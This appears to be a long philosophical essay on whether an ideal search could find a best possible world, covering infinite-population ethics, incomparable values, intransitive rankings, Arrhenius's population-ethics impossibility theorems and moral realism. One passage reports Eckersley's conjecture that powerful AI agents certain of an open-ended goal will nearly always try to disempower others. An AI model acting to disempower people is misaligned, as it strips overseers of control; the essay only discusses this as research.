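Climenhaga argues instead that our world is unsurpassed, though perhaps not uniquely best. He assumes that if God exists, God never stops creating people, and that everyone eventually enjoys a perfect and everlasting union with God. There would then be infinitely many lives, each of infinite value. He argues that on any plausible ranking of worlds of infinite value, no world is better than this one. He makes these strong assumptions partly because his opponents, who say that God could always add more people or reduce their suffering,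 should find them agreeable.

Rubio accepts the assumptions for the sake of argument but denies that they make the world impossible to improve. We can compare two worlds without working out a total for either. For each person or thing, we subtract its value in the first world from its value in the second, then add up the differences. Suppose the first world has infinitely many people, each with a welfare of 5, and the second is the same except that one of them has 6. Both totals are infinite, but the difference is 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. The differences add up to 1, so the second world is better.

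This seems right, so infinite value alone doesn't make a world unsurpassed. But Rubio says he is only trying to show that the arguments for a best world fail, and he leaves for another occasion his positive reasons for thinking there is none. He also thinks that formal theories should mostly follow our judgments about cases, so he doesn't expect the mathematics of infinity to determine how worlds rank.

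### Infinitely many people

Adding up differences works because we match each person with the same person in the other world. Many people think it shouldn't matter who gets which level of welfare, but this view leads to a contradiction when the population is infinite.

Worlds A and B contain the same people, one for each integer. In world A, everyone numbered 0 or above has a welfare of 1, and everyone below 0 has a welfare of 0. World B is the same except that person −1 also has a welfare of 1.

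| Person | … | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Person −1 is better off in B, and nobody is worse off. According to the Pareto principle, a world that is better for someone and worse for no one is better, so B is better than A. But we can also get B from A by giving each person the welfare that the next person up had, which only rearranges the same welfare levels. Under full impartiality, or anonymity, such a rearrangement makes a world neither better nor worse, so A and B are equally good. The two principles therefore can't both be true. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many people, because no rearrangement of a finite list of welfare levels helps someone without harming anyone.

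*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) keeps the Pareto principle and weakens impartiality. The weaker condition requires only that the comparison between two worlds stay the same when we reassign people's places in both in the same way. In our example, B can then be better than A.

But this weaker principle rules out a complete ranking, as Amanda Askell showed in 2018. Suppose that in a world called Even, the even-numbered people have 1 and the odd-numbered people have 0, and that in a world called Odd, the reverse holds. If everyone swaps places with a neighbour, Even becomes Odd and Odd becomes Even. So if Even were better than Odd, Odd would also have to be better than Even, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, Odd can't be better either.

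Even and Odd cannot be equally good either. Suppose they were, and reduce person 0's welfare in Even to 0. By the Pareto principle, the result is worse than Even, so it would also be worse than Odd. But it still has infinitely many people with welfare 1, and another rearrangement swaps it with Odd, so neither can be better than the other. Even and Odd are therefore not comparable.

We can add up the differences in welfare between two worlds person by person, as Rubio does, but should rank the worlds only if the order of addition doesn't affect the result. For Even and Odd, the differences are 1 and −1 over and over, and we can make the running total rise or fall without limit by reordering them, so this method doesn't rank them. Goodman and Lederman also prove that when each world has only finitely many different welfare levels, no ranking that satisfies their conditions compares more pairs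 than this one does. One of those conditions is that if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when each is averaged with a third world in the same proportions. As they point out, this rules out some forms of egalitarianism, so not everybody will accept it.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) tries to get more precise answers with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that behave much like ordinary ones. An endless sum of ones gets the value ω, and an endless sum of twos gets 2ω, exactly twice as much. Adding 7 to one term of a sum always raises the total by 7. But the order of the terms matters, so this method also gives up full impartiality.

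Some sums still have no settled value. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. To give the sum a hyperreal value, we have to choose whether the odd or the even positions count. We do this with an ultrafilter, which fixes such choices for every set of positions at once. If the odd positions count, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2, and if the even ones count, it is −ω/2. A world with these welfare levels is therefore infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on the choice. Ord says that no finite description can specify an ultrafilter, and prefers to treat such cases as indeterminate.

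### Rankings that nobody can write down

Economists usually study a more orderly case, in which generations follow one another forever and each has a welfare level between 0 and 1. An infinite list of these levels is called a utility stream. Economists require much less impartiality, only that a stream stays equally good when finitely many generations swap welfare levels. They ask whether a complete ranking of all streams can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto principle.

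Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking of infinite streams of well-being can treat generations equally and still favor any stream that is better for some generations and worse for none. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) sketches the proof. It starts by ranking stream A above stream B if, after finitely many generations in A trade places, A is at least as good as B for every generation and better for some. This leaves many pairs unranked, but Edward Szpilrajn proved that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. This step relies on the axiom of choice, which allows one member to be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, however large, even if nobody can state a rule for picking.

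We therefore know that such a ranking exists without having seen one. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody would ever be able to describe one explicitly, and Zame confirmed this in three steps:

- If we draw two streams at random, there is no well-defined probability that the second is at least as good as the first. In mathematical terms, the ranking isn't measurable.
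- If we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker axiom that is enough for almost all formal economics and classical analysis, we can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists.
- Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove of any ranking with an explicit definition that it meets all the conditions.

Zame also claimed that such a ranking must treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen disproved this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction* by slightly changing Svensson's argument to get a ranking in which one stream is better than the other in almost every pair. Zame's other theorems still hold, so the remaining problem is describing these rankings.

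Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result even for streams of zeros and ones. From any such ranking, he could construct a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Mathematicians can't prove that such a collection exists without some form of the axiom of choice. Lauwers borrows the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of this kind of proof to an announcement that a treasure exists, without disclosing where, and adds that in this case we also know nobody will ever find it.

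The difficulty comes from requiring all the conditions at once. Dubey and Laguzzi's *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) gives an explicit complete ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and favours the worse off, provided that every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest member, as it does if the levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ranking compares two streams by finding the first generation that is at the lowest level in one stream but above it in the other. The stream in which that generation is above the lowest level is better. If there is no such generation, the comparison is repeated at the next level up.

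But their ranking isn't impartial between generations. It puts 1, 0, 1, 1, … above 0, 1, 1, 1, …, although the only difference is that the first two generations have swapped places. We could instead give up completeness, and then adding up differences is an explicit rule.

A third possibility is a weaker Pareto principle that applies only when every generation gains. Zame points out that, for streams of zeros and ones, we can satisfy this principle by ranking the stream of all ones first and calling all the others equally good. This ranking is explicit, impartial and complete, and it has a single best outcome. But it treats a future in which only one generation suffers as no better than one in which every generation does.

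### Searching without the whole ranking

The theorems mean that nobody could give an ideal search an explicit rule for ranking every pair of infinite streams and prove that the rule meets all the conditions. Unlimited computation doesn't remove this limit, because a program is itself an explicit rule. The theorems don't apply to finite populations, where adding up everyone's welfare gives a complete ranking that is impartial and satisfies the Pareto principle.

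They also don't show that there is no best stream. If 1 is the highest possible level of welfare, the stream in which every generation has 1 is at least as good for everyone as any other stream, and better for someone. By the Pareto principle, it is the unique best stream under any of Svensson's rankings, so the machine could output it without having the ranking. But if welfare has no upper limit, every stream has a better one, because we can always raise one generation's level by 1.

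The missing rule matters when the best stream isn't available. Suppose resources allow only every other generation to flourish, and the choice is between 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Svensson's partial ranking doesn't compare these two, and Szpilrajn's theorem lets us extend it to a complete ranking that places either one higher. Both complete rankings are impartial in the economists' sense and satisfy the Pareto principle, so anyone who thinks only one is correct needs a further reason to prefer it.

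## Ties, incomparable goods and conflicting principles

If we go through a finite list of outcomes and always keep the better of two, we end up with a best one only if the scoring rule ranks every pair and never ranks outcomes in a circle. Some plausible rankings fail one of these conditions, and then even a list of three or four outcomes can lack a best one. Others meet both conditions but still have two outcomes tied for first place.

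### Exact ties

Suppose the search finds a world that no other surpasses. The list also includes its mirror image, where hearts are on the right and clocks run anticlockwise, but everyone has just as good a life. (The weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right, so the mirror world would need mirrored laws.) Unless left and right matter in themselves, the two worlds are equally good, so neither is uniquely best. The tie would disappear only if the original world were its own mirror image, with one half reflecting the other, and it would be odd if perfection required this.

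Ties like this do little harm, since whoever picks either world loses nothing. They are also easy to break. If one person in the mirror world gets an extra happy day, that world becomes better than the original.

### Joy and knowledge

Comparing worlds is harder when more than one thing matters. Suppose joy and knowledge are the only goods, and the machine scores four worlds on each. If joy has weight p, between 0 and 1, and knowledge has weight 1 − p, a world's value is p × joy + (1 − p) × knowledge.

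| World (joy, knowledge) | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 9) | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without a weight, we can say only that (6, 6) is better than (5, 5), because it has more of both goods. No world is better than any of the other three, but none of them is at least as good as all the rest, so none is best. With a weight, (9, 1) is best if p is above 0.625, (1, 9) is best if p is below 0.375, and (6, 6) is best in between. The best world therefore depends on the weight, which the four pairs of scores don't determine. Even "equal weights" means little until we choose the units, since measuring knowledge in units a tenth of the size would multiply every knowledge score by ten.

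Adding weighted scores is also only one possible rule. If the options were (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), (4, 4) would not win under any weights, because one of the others always scores at least 5. But if we multiply joy by knowledge, (4, 4) wins with 16, and the others score 9 each.

Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) interprets this to mean that no correct weights exist for trading them off, rather than that we have yet to discover them. The usual technical response is to do without weights and keep the whole "Pareto front", which contains every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another.

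*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. They could eliminate any rule that did worse than another on all three measures, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

A Pareto front can leave too many options open, however. If we add a fifth world with scores of (8.99, 9), the world (9, 1) stays on the front because it still has slightly more joy, although hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the fifth world over it. Wang also points out that options on a front may be equally good or may be incomparable. The front looks the same either way, so we need a different test to tell these cases apart.

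### The small-improvement argument

We can test whether two options are equally good by improving one slightly, as we did with the mirror world, and seeing whether it becomes better than the other. Joseph Raz used this test in 1986 on a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to.

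For our worlds, let A be (9, 1), B be (1, 9) and A+ be (9.1, 1). With one background assumption written out as premise 4, the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B.
5. So A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

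Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and premise 4 follows from the ordinary logic of equality. Critics mostly attack premises 1 and 3. Some think that either one of the two worlds is better or they tie, but we can't tell which. On this view, B might be slightly better than both A and A+, which would make premise 1 false.

Ignorance makes some choices hard, but it doesn't seem to explain every hard choice. Jean-Paul Sartre had a student who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. An ideal search would give him this information. Someone who blames ignorance can reply that the student would still not know which option is better, but they then have to explain why knowing everything else brings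 him no closer to the answer.

There are three main ways to interpret the argument if ignorance isn't the explanation.

Raz concluded that the options are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) notes that on this view even omniscience wouldn't produce a comparison. The machine could determine that no option is better than A or B, but it couldn't compare the two.

**Parity.** Chang herself thinks the argument overlooks a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her main example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. A small difference in a single respect surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is comparable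 with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

The reasoning resembles an old puzzle about heaps: if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the reasoning fails as the puzzle does, because "is comparable with" is vague. Chang had anticipated the objection and argued that her cases are not borderline ones. If she is right, the machine would report a definite relation between A and B. Neither would be best, since neither is at least as good as the other, but she thinks a choice between them could still be justified.

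John Broome, in *Value Incommensurability*, edited by Andersson and Herlitz (2022), compares "better" to "redder", which is vague because it has no exact boundary. Some purplish reds are neither definitely redder than a certain reddish orange nor definitely not redder. On a standard analysis of vagueness, a sentence is definitely true if it is true under every reasonable way of making the vague word precise.

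Suppose that, in the example of the four worlds, "better" leaves the weight on joy vague, so that any p from 0.3 to 0.7 is a reasonable way to make it precise. Each p gives a complete ranking with a best world. It is then definitely true that some world is best, but no particular world is definitely the best. The small-improvement argument also no longer works, because no value of p makes all its premises true. Premise 1 holds only at p = 0.5, where A and B both score 5, but A+ then scores 5.05 and is better than B.

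Broome used to rely on what he called the collapsing principle: if A is definitely not better than B, but it isn't definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who says that when choosing a holiday he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise ignores size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, so by the principle France is definitely better than Ireland, which would make France definitely large. By the same reasoning, comparing France with China would make France definitely not large. Broome still thinks that vagueness best explains hard choices, but he has to argue for this on other grounds.

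An ideal search would therefore report different things about (9, 1) and (1, 9):

| If the difficulty comes from | The machine reports | Is one at least as good as the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they tie | Yes |
| Incomparability | No comparison | No |
| Parity | On a par | No |
| Vagueness | Neither is definitely better | Definitely, but it is indefinite which |

We can't find out who is right by searching the table, because the machine's builders would have to decide which of these reports it can give. If they store each outcome's value as a single number, it will always report that one of any two outcomes is better or that they tie.

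None of the four views makes the search useless. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as all the others from choosing one that is not worse than any other. Both (9, 1) and (1, 9) pass the second, weaker test. But someone who applies the weaker test one choice at a time can end up with a world that is plainly worse than the one they started with. They could swap (9, 1) for (1, 8.9), which isn't worse, and then swap that for (8.9, 1), which isn't worse than (1, 8.9). A machine that compares all the options at once would never select (8.9, 1), because (9, 1) is better.

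### Rankings that run in circles

In that example the choices go downhill, but the ranking itself is consistent. Larry Temkin and Rachels (1998) argue that "better than" itself may not be transitive, meaning that A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Their best-known cases involve pain. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* presents the argument as three claims:

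- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
- There is a spectrum of unpleasant experiences, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
- Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Suppose pain has 100 levels of intensity, and each time we go down a level, the pain lasts ten times as long.

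| Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year |
| 99 | 10 years |
| 98 | 100 years |
| … | … |
| 1 | 10<sup>99</sup> years |

The first claim implies that a year at level 100 is better than ten years at level 99, which is better than a century at level 98, and so on. If "better than" is transitive, the year of agony is better than the 10<sup>99</sup> years of mild discomfort. But the third claim implies that the mild discomfort is better.

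If all these judgments are correct, every experience on the list is worse than some other one. The machine would have no unsurpassed outcome to report, although the list has only 100 entries. Its report would also depend on the order in which it compared the experiences. In the simplest circle, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A machine that starts with A and B keeps A, then finds that C is better and reports C. A machine that starts with B and C reports A.

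Rachels suggests that this might happen because the factors that matter when we compare A with C may not be the ones that matter when we compare A with B. For instance, duration seems to matter most when we compare neighbouring levels of pain, while intensity seems to matter most when we compare agony with mild discomfort.

Most philosophers would sooner give up one of the claims. "Taller than" and "heavier than" are transitive, and if "better" means having more goodness, a circle would require something to have more goodness than itself. Temkin denies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, so this may not persuade him. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, offers an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. He builds similar spectrums that mix good and bad experiences, and argues that anyone who accepts the reasoning about pain must also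 conclude that something good is worse than something that isn't good. He thinks this is impossible, and infers that the reasoning about pain is wrong somewhere.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve have argued that the three claims don't contradict transitivity. One gap in the argument for a contradiction is that "a little less intense" could mean smaller and smaller steps, which might never reach mild discomfort. Using 100 fixed levels closes this gap, but the first claim must then hold at every level.

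The third claim is also less secure than it looks, because nobody can imagine 10<sup>99</sup> years of discomfort. If badness is intensity multiplied by duration, the year of agony scores 100 and the mild discomfort 10<sup>99</sup>, so the discomfort is worse and the ranking is not circular. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can reject the first claim at some point on the scale. They must then say that some pain at level 31, for example, is no better than a pain at level 30, however much longer the milder pain lasts.

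In a gentler version of this, two neighbouring pains are on a par rather than ranked. But they have to stay on a par however much longer one of them lasts. Chang admits that this is generally implausible, since a large enough salary can make one of two careers better, though she thinks it may be plausible in some spectrums. If we also want mild discomfort to be better than agony, we need at least two such breaks. Suppose the only break is between levels 51 and 50. Level 50 is then better than level 1, which is better than level 100, which is better than level 51. By transitivity, level 50 is better than level 51, which contradicts the assumption that they are on a par.

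*Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* notes that there are several answers to which option in a spectrum is best overall, and that they don't depend on whether we accept transitivity. That weakens the case for giving it up. (*In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) suggests that Temkin's arguments may give us reason to doubt moral realism instead.)

### Four principles about populations

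The pain cases rely on judgments about particular experiences, and those judgments may be unreliable when the numbers are huge. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has derived similar conflicts from general principles about how to compare populations. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents one of Arrhenius's simplest theorems, which has four conditions that all apply when other things are equal.

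- **Quality:** some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have lives barely worth living.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take any group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. We can always add enough people at the lowest level that it would be at least as good for everybody to have the middle level instead.
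- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone has in the other, the first is better.

Each condition sounds reasonable. To show that they conflict, suppose that welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 all count as barely worth living, 1,000 people at level 100 are a population of the kind Quality requires, and a million extra people are enough for Inequality Aversion.

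| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at level 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at level 101 and 1,000,000 at level 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 |
| B | 1,001,000 at level 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |
| C | 1,001,000 at level 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 |

1. A+ is at least as good as A, by Dominance Addition.
2. B is at least as good as A+, by Inequality Aversion.
3. C is better than B, by Egalitarian Dominance.
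4. So C is better than A, by transitivity.
5. But A is at least as good as C, by Quality.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no transitive ranking satisfies all four conditions. The exact numbers don't matter. Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* requires only that some lives with positive welfare be comparable.

A finite set of populations can still have a best member. If we rank by total welfare, C is the best of the four, and if we rank by average welfare, A is. But the first ranking violates Quality and the second violates Dominance Addition. Any other complete and transitive ranking that the machine's owner might choose will also violate at least one condition on the list.

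### Dropping a condition

The obvious reply is that one of the conditions is false. Supporters of total welfare reject Quality and accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Several philosophers, including J. L. Mackie and R. M. Hare, have argued that we should accept it.

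Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replies that the same ranking has a worse implication. A population of 1,000 people in torment at level −100 and a million people at level 1 has a total of 900,000, so this view ranks it above A. He calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and points out that someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness could reject it but accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion. He then proves another impossibility theorem, whose conditions rule out only conclusions about as bad as this one. The theorem assumes that the ranking is transitive but not that it is complete, so giving up completeness doesn't avoid the result.

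Parfit hoped to reject Inequality Aversion by arguing that some worlds are only "imprecisely" comparable. He thought, for example, that neither Bach nor Einstein was definitely the greater genius, but that they were not exactly equal either. Such imprecision seems plausible for the enormous drop in our example, from level 101 to level 2, but we can reach the same result in many small steps. In Parfit's version of one step, the best-off people fall from 101 to 99 and the rest rise from 95 to 99. He suggested that even this change might not be an improvement, because the best things in life would be slightly worse. He admitted that this was implausible, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

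Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that welfare can fall without the best things in life getting worse. People could have sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering, so that their lives are only just worth living. Their welfare is lower because they have more bad things, not fewer good ones, so Parfit can't appeal to a loss of quality. If he therefore accepts that a vast number of such lives would be better than A, he must accept the same about duller lives. A population of the same size living on "muzak and potatoes" could have slightly higher welfare, and would then be better still by Egalitarian Dominance.

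It may not matter in practice which condition is false. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* suggests that every plausible ranking might support the same climate policy. But that agreement may not extend to the ideal search, which has to compare all possible populations.

### Accepting uncertainty

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as medical software or autonomous weapons, should not maximise an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, because any such function gives a complete ranking and will violate some strong moral intuition. Learning the function from human feedback wouldn't help, since the result would still be a complete ranking. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in the rejection of one condition while people disagree so much about which to reject.

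He proposes uncertainty instead, in one of two forms. The first lets a system treat some outcomes as not comparable. If the system can't compare A and C, a condition that requires A to be at least as good as C is "uncertainly satisfied" rather than violated. He proves that at least two conditions must be uncertainly satisfied, for the same reason that one break in the pain spectrum was not enough. If A+ is at least as good as A, B is at least as good as A+, and C is better than B, then C is better than A, so the system can't treat A and C as incomparable.

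The second form assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of our four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a probability of at least 1/4 of being violated, or at least 1/n in a circle with n steps. We can get exactly 1/4 for each condition by giving equal probability to four rankings that each violate a different one.

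An uncertain system still needs a way to decide what to do. It could ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, but Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal. He also sees a possible safety benefit in uncertainty. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents who are certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will do so only when the others probably threaten a wide range of goals.

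Uncertainty could be a sensible policy for hospital software while people still disagree about population ethics, but it is less help to someone who hopes that an ideal search will settle the disagreement. "Uncertain satisfaction" still fails to satisfy the conditions as Arrhenius states them, since they require particular populations to be at least as good as others. And if the probabilities describe our ignorance of the correct ranking, that ranking, whatever it is, still violates at least one of the four conditions.

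## Whether the lack of a best outcome counts against objective value

A ranking can lack a best outcome because its outcomes improve without end, because some of them are incomparable, or because they run in a circle. Some people conclude that there was never anything objective to find:

1. If value were objective, an ideal search would find one uniquely best outcome.
2. It would not find one.
3. So value is not objective.

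Premise 2 is uncertain, since any complete and consistent ranking of a finite list of outcomes has a best outcome, possibly tied. But even if premise 2 is true, the argument fails, because premise 1 is false. There is no largest whole number, yet 7 is greater than 5 whatever anyone thinks. Likewise, even if for every world there were a better one, a world where everyone is in torment could still be worse than one where everyone is happy.

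Gaps in a ranking don't make it subjective either. A box 90 cm long and 20 cm wide and deep won't fit inside a 50 cm cube, even diagonally, and the cube won't fit inside the box. A matchbox fits inside both. So "fits inside" ranks some pairs of containers but not others. Anyone can check these facts with a tape measure, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Someone might defend premise 1 by saying that if value is objective, every question about it must have an answer. The philosopher Michael Dummett tied realism about a subject to the principle that every statement about it is either true or false. But incomparable outcomes are consistent with this principle. If Music and Science are incomparable, then "Music is at least as good as Science" is false, and so is the reverse. Vague comparisons do violate the principle, but so do statements about exactly where Mount Everest ends, and Everest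 would exist even if nobody had ever seen it.

We could also make premise 1 true by definition, by calling values objective only if they single out one outcome. The conclusion would then just repeat premise 2.

### Gaps as evidence

A more careful anti-realist would say only that gaps make realism less likely. Let G be the claim that the ranking of outcomes has widespread gaps and ties, A the claim that rankings come from human attitudes, and R the claim that there is a stance-independent ranking. By Bayes' theorem:

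P(A | G) / P(R | G) = [P(G | A) / P(G | R)] × [P(A) / P(R)]

G therefore supports A over R if G is more probable given A than given R, and there are reasons to think it is. People form their attitudes in a small range of situations and have never needed a view on most pairs of possible universes. Their attitudes also conflict, so a ranking that includes only what everyone agrees on will leave many pairs unranked. Physical quantities such as mass, by contrast, rank every pair of objects.

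A commenter on the forum post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* gives a related reason, which is that anti-realism fits well with complex values and realism with simple ones. If value depends on what human beings are like, it can be complex because they are. A realist who believes in many basic values has to defend them against Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler theories. If there is only one basic value, there are no trade-offs between values to leave undecided.

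Realists can answer that there may be several objective goods, such as joy, knowledge and friendship, that can't be weighed exactly against each other. Gaps would then be as likely as if value came from attitudes. Suppose that A and R start out equally likely, and that G has a probability of 0.9 if value comes from attitudes or is objective and plural, but 0.1 if value is objective with only one good. The effect of learning G then depends on the probability a realist should have given to plural goods beforehand.

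| Probability of plural goods, given realism | P(G given R) | Probability of A after learning G |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.7 | 56% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. In the first row, G also raises the probability of plural goods, given realism, from 25% to 75%. So G counts in large part against the idea of a single objective good. But realists can't move to a lower row just because they noticed the gaps. They need independent reasons to believe in several goods, such as the common judgment that a life of blissful ignorance is missing something.

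Two outcomes can be incomparable even when only one good matters. Only welfare mattered in the infinite worlds Even and Odd, yet they were incomparable under the Pareto principle and a weak form of impartiality.

Another difficulty for the anti-realist is that we observe only that people find many comparisons hard, not G itself. Someone holding a suitcase in each hand might be unable to tell which is heavier, even after slipping a letter into one of them. Their judgments would follow the same pattern as in the small-improvement argument, although one suitcase is heavier or they weigh the same. Human judgments about value could have similar gaps even if the true ranking were complete.

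The result also depends on the starting odds. The same commenter cites a PhilPapers survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 27.7% anti-realism. If we used those figures as starting odds, about two to one for realism, the evidence in the first row would change them to about three to two against it. But this would count the same evidence twice, because the philosophers already knew about hard comparisons when they answered.

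### Realists who rely on gaps

Anti-realists often argue that if there were moral facts, fully informed and rational people would agree about them. Some realists reply that some moral questions have no determinate answer, so neither side in a dispute about them need be mistaken. Vasile (2010) examines this reply in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy* and finds versions of it in work by David Brink, Richard Boyd and Russ Shafer-Landau, among others.

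One problem with this reply is that ideally informed people should know when a question has no answer, so it's unclear why they would keep disagreeing instead of agreeing that it has none. Realists also often point out that people who argue about morality assume there is a right answer, and on this account that assumption is sometimes wrong. The reply also has to limit how many questions about value have no answer, because otherwise there would be few objective truths left for realists to defend.

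Vasile considers the suggestion that constructivists can explain the disagreement more easily. If moral truth is whatever idealised people would conclude, those people can't know in advance that a question has no answer, since nothing settles the matter before they reach their conclusions. But she argues that moral realism can also accommodate indeterminacy. If she is right, a realist can accept that some moral questions have no answer, but has to show that there is also plenty of agreement and that moral facts best explain it.

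### A unique best outcome proves just as little

Finding a uniquely best outcome wouldn't prove that value is objective either, as the rule of counting gold atoms suggested. If a scoring rule gives every outcome in a finite set a different score, one outcome must score highest. Even a machine that scored the 16 switch worlds by shuffling the numbers 1 to 16 would always find a unique winner.

A winner was guaranteed whether or not moral realism is true, so finding one is no evidence for or against it. It would be more interesting if people who had chosen their rules independently kept getting the same winner. But we have a reason to expect different winners, even from rules that agree about everything in ordinary life.

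### Agreement that breaks down at the extremes

Suppose one person ranks outcomes by joy and another by knowledge.

| Outcome | Joy | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A village in a famine | 1 | 2 |
| An ordinary town | 5 | 5 |
| A rich town with good schools | 8 | 7 |
| Minds in constant bliss that know nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Minds that know everything and enjoy nothing | 0 | 1,000 |

They rank the first three outcomes identically, and if they only ever saw places like these, they might never discover that their standards differed. Once we add the last two, each person's best outcome is the other's worst. A search for the optimum leads to such cases because they score highest.

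The same thing can happen within one person. Someone who learned what a good life is from towns where joy and knowledge rise together may never have had to decide which one mattered, and may find both extreme outcomes appalling. If value depends on that person's attitudes, there may be no fact about which way to extend them to such extremes. A realist can say that one extension is correct, but the ordinary cases we use to test moral theories fit both. We should therefore expect disagreement about the best outcome on either view.

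*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), part of the *Better Futures* essay series from the research organisation Forethought, describes this problem for the three main accounts of wellbeing. On these accounts, wellbeing consists in good experiences, in getting what you want, or in a list of goods that also includes things like friendship and knowledge. At present all three support giving people money, education and health care, but a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the accounts. The essay compares this to drawing curves through the same few points, where many curves fit the points equally well but take very different values elsewhere.

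The best outcome can also be much simpler than the values behind it. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* imagines an alien with all the usual human values and one stronger wish, to fill the universe with pure pleasure. The alien would behave much like a human until it had enough power to do this, and then it would produce a very simple universe. More generally, a few values that can always use more resources might dominate the far future, because people would soon satisfy the rest. So if a search ranked a uniform world highest, we couldn't infer that only one thing matters. But this reasoning assumes that values add up. If they multiply, the absence of even a value that needs few resources can ruin the total.

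### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best that humanity could achieve. They define a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This works even if there is no best possible future, because a percentile doesn't require a maximum. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%.

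These percentages come from comparing futures with gambles. If extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1, then a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the two. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

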